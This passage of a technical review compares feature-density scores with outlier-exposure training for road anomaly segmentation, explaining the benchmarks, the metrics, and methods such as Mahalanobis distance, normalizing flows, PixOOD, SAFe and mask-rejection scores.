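# Feature density versus training on pasted outliers in road anomaly segmentation

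## The benchmarks and how they score a method

In road anomaly segmentation, a program takes a photograph from a car's camera and marks the pixels of any object that the car's recognition network never learned. The network does semantic segmentation, which means it assigns a class to every pixel. Researchers usually train it on Cityscapes, a collection of labelled street scenes from European cities, and the standard evaluation uses 19 classes. Eight are people and vehicles (person, rider, bicycle, motorcycle, car, bus, truck and train), and eleven are parts of the setting (sky, vegetation, terrain, road, sidewalk, building, fence, wall, pole, traffic sign and traffic light). A pixel or object of one of these classes is an inlier.

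For each pixel, such a network produces 19 numbers, turns them into probabilities that sum to one, and picks the most probable class. It has no output for "none of these", so it labels a cow on the road as one of the known classes, or as a patchwork of several, and may label a lost tyre as road. The probabilities are a poor warning of these errors. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows a tiger that a leading network of the time labelled as a person with high confidence. Anomaly segmentation adds a score for each pixel, which should be high where the pixel probably belongs to an object outside the known classes.

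There are two main ways to get that score. A feature density score is high where a pixel's internal features are rare or distant compared with those of the inlier training images. In outlier exposure, researchers take objects from another photo collection (the negative objects), often paste them into street scenes, and train the network to respond differently to them than to inliers. Networks trained with outlier exposure usually lead the public rankings. How well that lead reflects performance on objects not used in training depends on what the test images contain and what the ranking metrics measure.

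### Five test sets

Most published results come from two benchmarks and five image sets. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) introduced RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21 and cleaned up an older set, LostAndFound. Fishyscapes (Blum and colleagues) includes a relabelled version of LostAndFound and a synthetic set called Static.

| Test set | Test images | Object types | Source of the anomalies | Area scored | Anomalous share of scored pixels | Test labels |
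|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | 100 | 26 | photographs from the web | whole scene | 14.4% | hidden |
| RoadObstacle21 | 327 | 31 | objects placed on real roads | road only | 0.3% | hidden |
| LostAndFound-NoKnown | 1,043 | 7 | objects placed on streets and car parks | road only | 0.8% | public |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 275 | 7 | same recordings as LostAndFound | whole scene | 0.3% | hidden |
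| Fishyscapes Static | 1,000 | 12 | cut-outs from Pascal VOC | whole scene | 2.5% | hidden |

RoadAnomaly21 has the most varied scenery of the five. Its images all show different places around the world. Animals are the most common anomalies, with 59 images containing only animals, 23 only unfamiliar vehicles such as jet skis, rickshaws and carriages, 7 both, and 11 other things such as cones and tents. The objects can be anywhere in the picture and range in size from 122 to 883,319 pixels. Annotators judged each object against the Cityscapes class definitions. Anything that fits a definition counts as normal, even if it looks odd, such as a car in an unusual colour. Objects that clearly fit none are anomalies. Background items of no interest to a driver, such as mountains, water and street lights, go into a void class that the scoring ignores. Anomalies cover 13.8% of all pixels, or 14.4%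 excluding void pixels.

The anomalies in RoadObstacle21 are far smaller, at 0.12% of all pixels. Chan and colleagues put objects such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps on roads in Germany and Switzerland and photographed them at different distances. Of the 327 images, 105 come from an earlier paper, *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020). Only the road is scored, so a false alarm on a house front doesn't affect a method's result. False alarms on cracks or patches of wet leaves lower the score considerably, because these areas still count as road. The task is formally to find any obstacle, known or unknown, but the objects were all chosen to lie outside the Cityscapes classes. The difficulty comes largely from domain shift, a change in roads, weather, camera or country between training and test images while the known classes stay the same. The images cover seven road surfaces,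 including gravel, brick and wet asphalt in low sun. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023), a survey, describes them as daytime pictures in clear weather. Another 85 images, taken at night and in snowstorms, form a separate track, which Chan and colleagues kept out of their main numbers because the shift was so large.

LostAndFound is older, and its images are much closer to the training data of a Cityscapes network because its makers used the same recording setup as Cityscapes. The images are filmed from a car driving towards lost cargo on streets and in car parks in Germany. The original test set has 1,203 images, but some of the objects labelled as hazards are children and bicycles, which a Cityscapes network is already trained to recognise. Chan and colleagues removed those images and some with faulty labels, and called the remainder LostAndFound-NoKnown.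 The image count overstates the variety of the dataset because the images are video frames. One sequence supplies 18 of them, several nearly identical.

Published counts for this dataset also differ. Chan and colleagues find 9 object types in the full test set, while *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes* (2021) gives 37, presumably because Chan and colleagues group the objects more coarsely. The dataset is still in use. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, a 2025 survey by Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, bases its comparison on LostAndFound-NoKnown and the RoadObstacle21 track. The dataset's labels are public, so a team could tune its method on the test images.

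Fishyscapes Lost and Found uses the same recordings. Blum and colleagues removed the children and bicycles, thinned out the repetitive sequences, and labelled the whole image, so that a false alarm on a building counts. They published 100 images for validation and withheld the labels of 275 others from different locations. Scores on the two sets are not interchangeable, and a table headed "Fishyscapes" may report either. Chan and colleagues, for instance, report scores on the 100 validation images.

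Static is the only synthetic set of the five. Its anomalies are objects cut from Pascal VOC, a general collection of labelled photographs, and pasted onto Cityscapes validation images. Blum and colleagues used twelve Pascal classes, all absent from Cityscapes: aeroplane, bird, boat, bottle, cat, chair, cow, dog, horse, sheep, sofa and TV monitor. Software gives each object a random size and position, placing mammals more often in the lower half and birds and aeroplanes more often in the upper half. It then adjusts the cut-out to resemble a Cityscapes image, but cannot correct shadows and lighting without a 3D model. Some backgrounds also get synthetic fog to prevent cheating by comparing the picture with the original.

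Any such procedure can leave a paste artefact, a visible trace of the cutting and pasting that a network can learn to detect instead of the object. Blum and colleagues included real images partly to expose methods that respond to these traces. They also built a third set, Fishyscapes Web, with new objects from the internet every three months, to test methods on anomalies collected after the methods were submitted.

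### What COCO has in common with Cityscapes and with the tests

Negative objects often come from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a collection of well over a hundred thousand everyday photographs with an outline around each labelled object. Its 80 object categories include people, vehicles, some street furniture, ten kinds of animal (bird, cat, dog, horse, sheep, cow, elephant, bear, zebra and giraffe), bags, sports equipment, tableware, food, furniture, electronics and small household items.

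Eight of COCO's 80 classes are also Cityscapes classes: person, bicycle, car, motorcycle, bus, train, truck and traffic light. A ninth, the stop sign, is a kind of traffic sign. Cityscapes also has a separate class for riders, whom COCO labels as persons. Anyone who trains a network to treat COCO objects as unknown has to remove these categories first, or the training data will label cars as both known and unknown. Chan and colleagues' maximised entropy method uses only COCO images that show no Cityscapes class.

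The remaining COCO categories still overlap with the tests. All twelve of the Pascal classes in Static have a counterpart in COCO, though a few names differ (couch for sofa, TV for TV monitor). A network trained on COCO cut-outs has learned to flag cows, even though the particular cow in a Static image may be new to it. This is category overlap, where the test anomalies are the same types of object as the negative objects. In RoadAnomaly21, two thirds of the images contain an animal, and COCO includes many of the larger animals that wander onto roads. The overlap is more mixed in RoadObstacle21, where COCO's teddy bear category is a match for the stuffed toys but no category covers a tree stump or a sleigh.

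Blum and colleagues avoided the most direct form of this problem in their baselines by not training on Pascal VOC, the source of the test objects. They instead used the void regions of Cityscapes to represent the unknown.

### From pixel scores to a ranking

Every method gives each pixel a score, and pixels that score above a chosen threshold are flagged as anomalous. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are really anomalous, and recall is the share of anomalous pixels that are flagged. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP), which SegmentMeIfYouCan calls AuPRC, is the area under the precision-recall curve over all thresholds. Both benchmarks use it as their main pixel measure because it focuses on the rare class. Random scoring gives an AP equal to the anomalous share of the scored pixels, which is about 14% on RoadAnomaly21 and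 0.3% on RoadObstacle21. An AP of 40% is therefore modest on RoadAnomaly21 but substantial on RoadObstacle21.

The second measure is FPR95, the share of normal pixels that a method wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the anomalous pixels. Lower is better. FPR95 measures performance only at this demanding setting, and it can rank two methods in the opposite order from AP.

Suppose a scene has 20 anomalous pixels and 1,000 normal ones. Method A gives its 18 highest scores to anomalous pixels but ranks the last two below 500 normal pixels. Method B gives its 20 highest scores to normal pixels, perhaps on a drain cover, and ranks all 20 anomalous pixels straight after them. A's precision is 100% up to 90% recall, and its AP is about 90%. B's precision never exceeds 50%, and its AP is about 32%. At 95% recall, which here means detecting 19 of the 20 anomalous pixels, A also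 flags 500 normal pixels, so its FPR95 is 50%. B flags only 20, so its FPR95 is 2%.

Reversals like this happen with real methods. On the 30 public validation images of RoadObstacle21, Chan and colleagues measured an AP of 90.4% and an FPR95 of 98.9% for road inpainting, a method that repaints the road and detects differences from the original. Image resynthesis, a related method that reconstructs the whole picture, had an AP of 70.3% and an FPR95 of 1.3%.

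A low FPR95 can still mean many false positives when anomalous pixels are rare. On RoadObstacle21, normal pixels outnumber obstacle pixels by more than 300 to 1, so an FPR95 of 1% means about three false positives for every obstacle pixel. On RoadAnomaly21, the ratio is about 6 to 1, so the same FPR95 means roughly one false positive for every 17 anomalous pixels.

Both pixel measures let big objects dominate. The largest anomaly in RoadAnomaly21 weighs as much as seven thousand of the smallest. To correct for this, SegmentMeIfYouCan adds component F1, which counts connected regions of anomalous pixels and gives each the same weight whatever its size. For a true region $k$, take all the predicted regions that touch it, remove any pixels that belong to other true regions, and call what is left $P$. The overlap, counted in pixels, is

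$$\mathrm{sIoU}(k)=\frac{|k\cap P|}{|k\cup P|}.$$

This is the usual intersection over union, except that it forgives a prediction for spilling onto a neighbouring anomaly. If one blob neatly covers two equal-sized boxes side by side, ordinary intersection over union gives each box about 0.5, while sIoU gives each close to 1. A true region counts as found (TP) if its sIoU exceeds a cut-off $\tau$ and as missed (FN) otherwise. A predicted region counts as a false alarm (FP) if the share of it that lies on true anomalies is $\tau$ or less. Then

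$$F_1(\tau)=\frac{2\,\mathrm{TP}}{2\,\mathrm{TP}+\mathrm{FN}+\mathrm{FP}},$$

and the published figure is the average over eleven cut-offs from 0.25 to 0.75. The measure is still current; *OoDDINO* (2025) reports it alongside AP and FPR95. It does not ask a method to tell one animal in a herd from the next. For that purpose RWTH Aachen's *OoDIS* (2024) relabelled the SegmentMeIfYouCan and Fishyscapes Lost and Found images object by object.

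Component F1 is computed on predicted regions, so it needs one fixed threshold. Unless a team submits its own masks, SegmentMeIfYouCan picks the threshold that gives the best pixel-level balance of precision and recall on each dataset. It then discards predicted regions smaller than 500 pixels on the anomaly track or 50 on the obstacle track. The threshold and the size limits both draw on the true labels. A car on the road has no such labels, and *Segment Every Out of Distribution Object* (2024) found that the range of thresholds that work well is quite narrow for existing methods. The benchmark score is therefore somewhat higher than a fixed setting would achieve in use. AP and FPR95 do not require a threshold chosen in advance, so they do not measure how hard it is to choose one.

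All of these measures pool the pixels of the whole dataset and apply the same threshold to every image, so a method's scores must be comparable across images. For example, two images might each have 90 normal and 10 anomalous pixels. In the first, normal pixels score up to 0.2 and anomalous ones 0.3 to 0.4. In the second, which shows an unfamiliar road surface, normal pixels score 0.5 to 0.7 and anomalous ones 0.8 to 0.9. AP is 100% on each image alone. When the images are pooled, the normal pixels of the second rank above the anomalies of the first, so AP drops to about 57% and FPR95 rises to 50%. A low pooled AP can therefore mean that a method separates anomalies from the road poorly, or only that its scores shift between scenes. This distinction matters for feature density scores on unusual roads.

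### The "requires OoD data" column

Both benchmarks' results tables have a column headed "requires OoD data", where OoD stands for out-of-distribution. A tick means the method used examples from outside the known classes to train or fit its detector. Submitters may use such data but are expected to declare it, and Fishyscapes checks the declaration against the publication linked to the entry.

Blum and colleagues point out that if the normal images A and the outliers B are both public, nobody can tell from the score alone whether a method separates A from everything else or has only learned to separate A from B. They regard the second as overfitting. Hidden test labels and the changing objects of Fishyscapes Web help prevent it, but neither protects a fixed test set whose object types anyone can guess.

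Methods with a tick get very different amounts of help from outliers. The void classifier has one, although its outliers are only the leftover regions of Cityscapes. One version of the feature density score in Fishyscapes also has one, and it uses a small validation set with outliers to decide how to weight the network's layers. Another version takes the minimum over the layers, so it needs no such fit and has a cross. Maximised entropy, which retrains the network on COCO images, has the same tick. It is less clear how tuning should count. Blum and colleagues used validation images with anomalies to choose the layer for their nearest-neighbour density score, but that score has a cross.

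The column also doesn't show which outliers a team used, how many there were, or whether they resemble the test objects. SegmentMeIfYouCan lets participants choose their own network and training data, and even its first entries differed in this respect. The learned feature density score used a network that reached 80.3% mean intersection over union on ordinary Cityscapes segmentation, while the network used for maximised entropy reached 89.3%.

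## Scores that need no negative objects

Two families of scores, feature density and mask rejection, can run on inlier data alone. The mask-rejection score comes from mask transformers, a newer kind of segmentation network, and is high where no predicted mask of a known class covers the pixel. Several of these methods also have a version that uses negative objects, so the same name can be marked as using them in one results table and as not using them in another.

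Both families use features, which are vectors of several hundred numbers that the early layers of a segmentation network compute for each small area of the image. Areas with similar content tend to get similar vectors. In an ordinary network, the last layer converts each vector into class scores. Density scores instead measure how common similar vectors were in training.

### Mahalanobis distance

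The simplest description of the training features gives each class a centre and a spread. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, did this for networks that classify whole images, and Chan and colleagues applied it to single pixels. For each class $c$, one computes the mean $\mu_c$ of the features of its training pixels and their covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$, which records how much the features vary in each direction. A pixel with feature vector $h$ then gets the score

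$$s(h)=\min_{c}\,(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma_c^{-1}(h-\mu_c),$$

the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. Because of the inverse covariance, a deviation counts for little in a direction where the class varies a lot anyway, and for much where the class hardly varies.

Suppose there are two features and two classes, and the features are uncorrelated within each class. Road pixels centre on (0, 0), with a variance of 4 in the first feature and 0.25 in the second. Car pixels centre on (6, 4), with a variance of 1 in both. Pixel A, at (3, 0), is further from the road centre in plain distance than pixel B, at (0, 2). But road pixels vary more in the first feature, so A's squared Mahalanobis distance to road is 9/4 = 2.25, while B's is 4/0.25 = 16. Both pixels are further from car (25 and 40), so their scores are their distances to road, and B looks more anomalous.

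Lee and colleagues used a single covariance for all classes. With equal numbers of road and car pixels, the shared variances here would be 2.5 and 0.625, and the scores would become 3.6 and 6.4. The order stays the same, but B stands out much less because including the varied cars increases the variance used for roads. The shared matrix has a theoretical advantage. If every class is a Gaussian cloud of the same shape, ranking by distance is the same as ranking by the density of the nearest class. With separate covariances the two rankings can differ, because the distance doesn't account for how compact each cloud is.

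On whole images, the plain distance worked only moderately well. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it with pictures of house numbers. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images, the distance rejected 54.5% of the house numbers, compared with 32.5% for the classifier's highest class probability. Slightly perturbing the input and using a weighted combination of several layers raised the distance's rejection rate to 96.4%. They fitted the layer weights on validation samples, though they report that tuning on inliers alone works about as well. The pixel version of Chan and colleagues uses only the next-to-last layer, so it needs no such weights. It takes 64 seconds per image, compared with about one second for the highest class probability on the same network.

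### Normalizing flows

One oval cloud per class is a crude picture of something as varied as "building". Blum and colleagues therefore replaced the Gaussians with a normalizing flow, a network that learns an invertible mapping $g$ from a feature vector $z$ to another vector $\eta$ of the same length. Training shapes the mapping so that the inlier features, once mapped, follow a standard Gaussian distribution. The density of the original vector follows from

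$$\log p(z)=\log p(\eta)+\log\left|\det\frac{dg}{dz}\right| .$$

The first term on the right is high when the mapped vector lies near the centre of the Gaussian. The second term corrects for stretching by the mapping. For example, a one-dimensional feature with a standard deviation of 0.5 needs the mapping $g(z)=2z$. A value of 0.5 maps to 1, where the standard Gaussian has a density of 0.242. The mapping doubles distances, so the density at 0.5 is twice that, or 0.484.

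Computing the determinant would normally be slow with hundreds of dimensions. Blum and colleagues build their flow mostly from coupling layers, which avoid this problem. Each coupling layer splits the vector in two, leaves one part unchanged, and scales and shifts the other by amounts that it computes from the unchanged part. The layer is easy to invert, and its determinant is the product of the scaling factors. Stacking many of these layers and shuffling the components between them can represent a complicated distribution.

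Training raises the average log-density of the Cityscapes features. At test time, the score is the negative log-density at each position of the feature map, interpolated to the full image size. This learned embedding density needs no class labels and leaves the segmentation network unchanged. Because the layers differ in size, their densities differ in scale, so Blum and colleagues subtract each layer's average training score before combining layers. They then take the minimum over layers, which flags a pixel only if its features are rare in all of them.

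A density score of this kind responds to anything unusual about a pixel's appearance, not only to unfamiliar objects. Fishyscapes Web gave an early example. Between its March and June 2019 editions, Blum and colleagues improved the software that blends the pasted objects into the street scenes, and the AP of the minimum version fell from 78.9% to 41.9%. The AP of the void classifier, which was trained on leftover regions of Cityscapes, rose slightly, from 52.9% to 56.8%. The June edition also used new objects, so the blending may not explain the whole drop, but Blum and colleagues took it as a sign that feature-based scores are sensitive to visual appearance. Paste artefacts are usually discussed as a weakness of training on pasted objects, but they can also inflate the score of a method that was never trained on pasted objects.

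### Nearest neighbours

It is also possible to skip the modelling and keep the training features themselves. Galesso, Argus and Brox (2022), in *Far Away in the Deep Space*, store a library of 100,000 feature vectors from the training images. For a test vector $t$ they find the $k$ closest library vectors and average the distances:

$$s(t)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{r\in N_k(t)}\lVert t-r\rVert ,\qquad k=3,$$

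where $N_k(t)$ is the set of those $k$ neighbours. To keep rare classes represented, they choose the library separately for each class, picking vectors that between them cover the class well.

Blum and colleagues tried a neighbour-based density on Fishyscapes and found it weaker than their flow. Galesso and colleagues attribute the difference to the features. On RoadAnomaly, a 60-image predecessor of RoadAnomaly21, the pure distance score had an AP of 27.8% with a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 79.5% with a small vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates every patch to every other. Both networks had learned the same segmentation task from the same street scenes. The gap seems to be partly because a transformer divides its feature vector into groups, called heads. When Galesso and colleagues retrained the transformer with fewer heads, detection became much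 worse, and a convolutional network improved when they gave it a similar grouping.

The full method, cDNP, rescales the distance and a second score, each by its own minimum and maximum on the training set, and then adds them. The second score is the negative logarithm of the summed exponentials of the network's class outputs, which is high when no class gets strong support. Adding it raises AP from 27.8% to 33.6% for the ResNet, but only from 79.5% to 79.8% for the transformer.

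Galesso and colleagues chose their network snapshots by segmentation accuracy, although they saw anomaly detection peak earlier in training and then decline. This was the stricter choice, because choosing snapshots by anomaly detection would have required looking at anomalies. They also tried the score on a network trained with outlier exposure and list that version beside the others for Fishyscapes Lost and Found. But their comparison focuses on methods without such training because, in their view, outlier exposure makes the unknown no longer completely unknown.

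The features raise a similar concern. All the encoders in this study were pretrained on ImageNet, a labelled photo collection that includes more than a hundred breeds of dog. A detector fitted only to Cityscapes may therefore use features that already help to distinguish dogs. Unlike outlier exposure, this pretraining does not label dogs as anomalies, but "inlier data only" describes just the last stage of the network's training.

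### PixOOD

PixOOD, which Vojíř, Šochman and Matas published in 2024, takes this reliance on general features further. It doesn't adapt the feature extractor to driving at all. The features come from DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from a huge unlabelled image collection, and its weights stay frozen. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026), a follow-up on speed, sets out the steps:

1. A small network with four layers converts each patch's feature vector into one score per known class.
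2. A clustering procedure condenses the training patches of each class into 1,000 prototypes, so "road" can cover a thousand typical appearances instead of one average.
3. For each class $c$, the method gives the patch a coordinate $z_c$ and compares two densities there, one fitted to the inliers of that class and a reference density that stands for everything else. Their ratio is $r(z_c)$.
4. It converts the ratio into a rank among the training data of the class, $F_c(r(z_c))$.

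The ratio comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. If both densities are correct, no other test catches more outliers at the same rate of false alarms. But nobody knows the true density of unknown objects, and PixOOD assumes a reference density rather than learning one from negative objects.

The rank makes classes comparable. A value of 0.02 for road means that the patch fits the road class worse than 98% of the road patches in training. The final score is high only when the rank is low for every class, so a patch that fits road poorly but sidewalk well gets a low score.

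Good pretrained features can still give poor results with a cruder score. In *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation with Foundation Models*, Nayal, Salloum and colleagues (2025) use InternImage, a large convolutional network fine-tuned on Cityscapes. They group each image's features into five clusters and flag a cluster when more than 30% of its pixels have weak class scores. On RoadAnomaly, this method achieved an AP of 50.0% and an FPR95 of 61.6%, both far worse than cDNP's results.

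### SAFe

The methods so far score each position separately, so the resulting map is often speckled, with half a tyre scoring high and the other half low. In *SAFe* (September 2026), Delić, Runtas and colleagues pool the densities over whole segments. Their method combines a density model with a clean-up step that also works on other methods' scores.

The density model starts from two frozen networks of the DINOv3 family, the successor of DINOv2. One is a vision transformer and the other a convolutional network (ConvNeXt), which keeps more local detail. Delić and colleagues take one feature map from the transformer and two from the ConvNeXt, and train a normalizing flow on each. Unlike the flow in Fishyscapes, these flows also receive the class label. The result is a separate density $p(z\mid y)$ for each of the 19 Cityscapes classes $y$, and the overall density weights them by how frequent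 the classes are:

$$p(z)=\sum_{y}p(z\mid y)\,P(y).$$

Training uses only patches in which one class covers more than 90% of the area. The three density maps have different scales, so the method normalizes each by its median and typical deviation, adds them, and reverses the sign of the sum.

The clean-up step uses SAM3, a general segmentation model that outlines objects when prompted with points or words. A regular grid of points first yields a large number of overlapping masks. Each mask $n$ gets a score $s_n$, the average anomaly score inside it, and each pixel gets a weighted average over the masks that cover it:

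$$S_{\text{seg}}(x)=\frac{\sum_n s_n M_n(x)}{\sum_n M_n(x)},$$

where $M_n(x)$ is SAM3's confidence, between 0 and 1, that pixel $x$ belongs to mask $n$. If a pixel belongs to one mask with a score of 6 at confidence 0.9 and to another with a score of 2 at confidence 0.1, it ends up with 5.6. The method then prompts SAM3 with the words "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" and "sky", and sets every pixel in the resulting masks to the lowest score in the image.

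SAFe trains on no negative objects. Delić and colleagues emphasize this because three other recent methods that build on DINOv2 features (FlowCLAS, UEM and ULRE) depend on outlier exposure. SAFe's normalization statistics do come from a validation set that contains anomalous pixels, and the ablations that compare layers and flow designs also use validation sets with anomalies, but neither amounts to training on negative objects. SAM3 is a bigger qualification, because it has learned from a vast number of outlined objects and so has general knowledge of objects and their boundaries that a plain density score lacks.

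On the hidden test sets, SAFe reaches an AP of 95.5% and an FPR95 of 0.04% on RoadObstacle21, the best values in the paper's comparison. On RoadAnomaly21 it has 95.9% and 4.1%, slightly behind the 96.3% and 2.0% of UNO, a mask-based method that trains on negative objects. So a density method without negatives can now match the best methods, at least with newer features and a second foundation model, SAM3. Delić and colleagues also ran three methods with and without the SAM3 step on the public validation sets, and the table gives the AP in percent.

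| Method | SAM3 step | RoadAnomaly | Fishyscapes Static | Fishyscapes Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFe | off | 89.7 | 97.5 | 60.4 |
| SAFe | on | 93.7 | 99.6 | 81.3 |
| PixOOD | off | 66.4 | 96.6 | 40.6 |
| PixOOD | on | 77.8 | 95.9 | 73.1 |
| UNO | off | 88.5 | 98.0 | 81.8 |
| UNO | on | 88.6 | 99.4 | 89.1 |

Without SAM3, SAFe matches UNO on RoadAnomaly, where the objects are large, but trails it by 21 points on the small objects of Lost and Found. Adding SAM3's segments closes much of that gap and helps PixOOD even more. Much of the weakness of density scores on small obstacles therefore seems to come from their coarse, patchy maps. But the segments also raise SAFe's FPR95 on Lost and Found from 2.5% to 11.0%. The word "road" is a likely cause, because if SAM3 includes a small obstacle in its road mask, the method gives that obstacle the lowest score in the image, and it is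 missed at any reasonable threshold.

Two ablations tested the density model, with results averaged over the three validation sets. With a single flow, adding the class labels raised AP from 58.0% to 68.7%. The choice of features mattered more. AP was 27.6% for a flow on a transformer with supervised ImageNet training and 77.5% for a flow on the DINOv3 transformer. These two transformers differ in design as well as training, but AP also rose from 51.9% to 68.7% between the two ConvNeXt networks, which have the same design. Comparing an old density score with a new outlier-exposure method therefore reveals little about the effect of negative objects unless both use the same features.

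Delić and colleagues also tested SAFe on three other benchmarks:

- On OoDIS, which reuses images from SegmentMeIfYouCan and Fishyscapes but scores each object separately, SAFe beat the previous best method in their comparison on all three image sets, for example by 41.7% to 27.2% AP on RoadObstacle21.
- On PANIC, a driving dataset that sorts its anomalies into categories, its AP was marginally below the best competitor (94.9% against 95.7%) and its FPR95 clearly better (23.4% against 35.3%).
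- On ISSU, a large dataset from 2025, the Cityscapes-trained version led on static road obstacles with an AP of 93.8%. On the static general anomalies it had only 32.1%, where the mask-based RbA had 56.4%, though RbA's FPR95 was 80.7% and SAFe's 16.9%.

The last result suggests that SAFe's leaderboard scores don't show how well density methods work in general. SAFe is also far too slow for a moving car, since it takes 7.7 seconds per image, three quarters of which is spent on SAM3.

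### Mask transformers

An ordinary segmentation network classifies an image pixel by pixel, while a mask transformer such as Mask2Former predicts regions first. It starts with a fixed set of learned vectors called queries, often a hundred. Query $i$ gathers information from the whole image and produces a mask $m_i(x)$ and a set of class probabilities $p_i(k)$. The mask value, from 0 to 1, indicates whether pixel $x$ belongs to the region, and the class probabilities apply to the region as a whole. They cover the $K$ known classes and an extra "no object" class for queries that don't match any region in the image.

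To label a pixel, the network adds up the support for each class over all queries,

$$L_k(x)=\sum_i p_i(k)\,m_i(x),$$

and picks the class with the largest sum. In an ordinary network the class probabilities of a pixel must add up to one, so some known class always gets a share. Here all the sums can be close to zero, because no mask covers the pixel or because the masks that do are "no object". Three groups turned this into an anomaly score in 2023, each slightly differently.

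*RbA*, by Nazir Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues, stands for "rejected by all". It treats each $L_k$ as the output of a separate detector for class $k$ and adds them up:

$$\mathrm{RbA}(x)=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\tanh L_k(x).$$

The hyperbolic tangent limits each class's contribution to at most one. The score reaches its maximum, near zero, when every class rejects the pixel.

Grcić, Šarić and Šegvić, in *On Advantages of Mask-Level Recognition for Outlier-Aware Segmentation*, judge each mask before they turn to the pixels. Their score, EAM, takes the highest known-class probability of each mask and adds these up wherever the masks apply:

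$$\mathrm{EAM}(x)=-\sum_i m_i(x)\,\max_{k\le K}p_i(k).$$

*Maskomaly*, by Ackermann, Sakaridis and Yu, is a post-processing step for a finished network. Leaving aside its additional clean-up, the idea is to keep only the masks whose best known class exceeds a confidence cut-off $\theta$, and to see what remains uncovered:

$$s(x)=1-\max_{i:\,\max_k p_i(k)>\theta}m_i(x).$$

An example street scene contains a dog on the road and an unusual trailer at the kerb. One query produces a road mask with a probability of 0.98 for road, and another produces a car mask with a probability of 0.92 for car. Both assign the rest of their probability to "no object". A third query outlines the dog but assigns all its probability to "no object", so it adds nothing to any score. The scores for one pixel from each region are shown below, with higher scores meaning more anomalous.

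| Pixel | Road mask | Car mask | RbA | EAM | Maskomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 0.97 | 0.01 | −0.75 | −0.96 | 0.03 |
| Dog | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.07 | −0.07 | 0.95 |
| Trailer | 0.02 | 0.95 | −0.72 | −0.89 | 0.05 |

For the trailer pixel, RbA is $-(\tanh(0.92\times0.95)+\tanh(0.98\times0.02))=-0.72$, and the other entries are calculated the same way. All three scores pick out the dog easily, but none usefully separates the trailer from the road, because the car mask includes the trailer.

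The scores diverge when the network is unsure which class to assign. Suppose the query over the trailer gives 0.46 to car and 0.46 to truck. EAM counts only the larger value, so the trailer's score rises from −0.89 to −0.46. Maskomaly, with a cut-off of 0.5 or more, drops the mask, and the score rises to 0.98. RbA's score falls from −0.72 to −0.84, because two classes with middling values add up to slightly more than one class with a high value. RbA therefore treats an object that is probably either a car or a truck as known, which is sensible for a van but wrong for a strange trailer.

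### What each family should get wrong

Density scores should be less accurate on unfamiliar roads. In the two-feature example above, a gravel surface might lie at (1, 2.5), a little outside anything in Cityscapes. Its squared distance is 25.25 to road and 27.25 to car, so it scores 25.25, well above the 16 of pixel B. If B belongs to a real obstacle, the gravel ranks as more anomalous than the obstacle, and it covers many more pixels. In the first results of their benchmark, Chan and colleagues attribute the poor performance of both the Mahalanobis distance and the embedding density on RoadObstacle21 to domain shift. The embedding density had an AP of 0.8% there, compared with 61.7% on the Cityscapes-like streets of LostAndFound-NoKnown. PixOOD's thousand prototypes per class can't fix this if none of them represents gravel. Features learned from a much broader image collection might, if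 they place gravel close to asphalt. SAFe avoids the problem by prompting a second model with words to find the road.

Resolution is the other weak point. When each feature vector covers 16 by 16 pixels, an obstacle of 50 pixels fills only about a fifth of that area, so its features blend with those of the road around it. Galesso and colleagues name small anomalies as the main limitation of their method for this reason.

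Mask rejection should do better on small objects, since masks have sharp outlines, and worse on anything the model assigns to a known class. Its errors cover whole regions. When Galesso and colleagues compared score maps, RbA had cleaner contours but starker misses and false alarms. An odd road surface may raise no false alarm if the road mask extends over it, but the whole surface may be flagged if the mask stops at its edge.

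If known classes absorb more than 5% of the anomalous pixels, a threshold low enough to catch 95% of them also flags ordinary road and cars, so FPR95 should be very high even if AP stays respectable. EAM without negatives fits this pattern on RoadAnomaly21, with an AP of 76.3% and an FPR95 of 93.9% in the table of Galesso and colleagues. A density score is more likely to detect the trailer, because an object can have "car" as its nearest class and still be far from every car in the training set, provided the features preserve the difference. Training a network only to name 19 classes does little to separate trailers from cars in its features, which may be one reason why frozen general-purpose features work so well for density scores.

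Training on negative objects could in principle fix either failure, by teaching the network to reject trailers or to separate asphalt from obstacles more widely. Researchers have built versions trained this way for only some of the methods.

| Method | Family | Version that uses outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | density | none for the pixel version; the image version can fit layer weights on outliers |
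| Embedding density | density | layer weights fitted on a small set with anomalies |
| Nearest neighbours (cDNP) | density | yes, on a network trained with outlier exposure |
| PixOOD | density | none; UEM and ULRE learn a similar ratio from negatives |
| SAFe | density | none |
| RbA | mask rejection | yes, fine-tuned on negative objects |
| EAM | mask rejection | yes, trained with negative objects |
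| Maskomaly | mask rejection | none |

The two versions of RbA are often confused. Galesso and colleagues list RbA among the methods without outlier exposure, while Nayal, Salloum and colleagues present it as a typical example of outlier exposure, and each description is correct for the version cited.

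## Training on pasted objects, and what theory predicts

Outlier exposure began as a method for classifying whole photographs. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, kept a classifier's usual training loss and added a second loss on pictures from an unrelated collection. In its simplest form, training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{in}}\big[L(f(x),y)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{out}}\big[L_{OE}(f(x'))\big],$$

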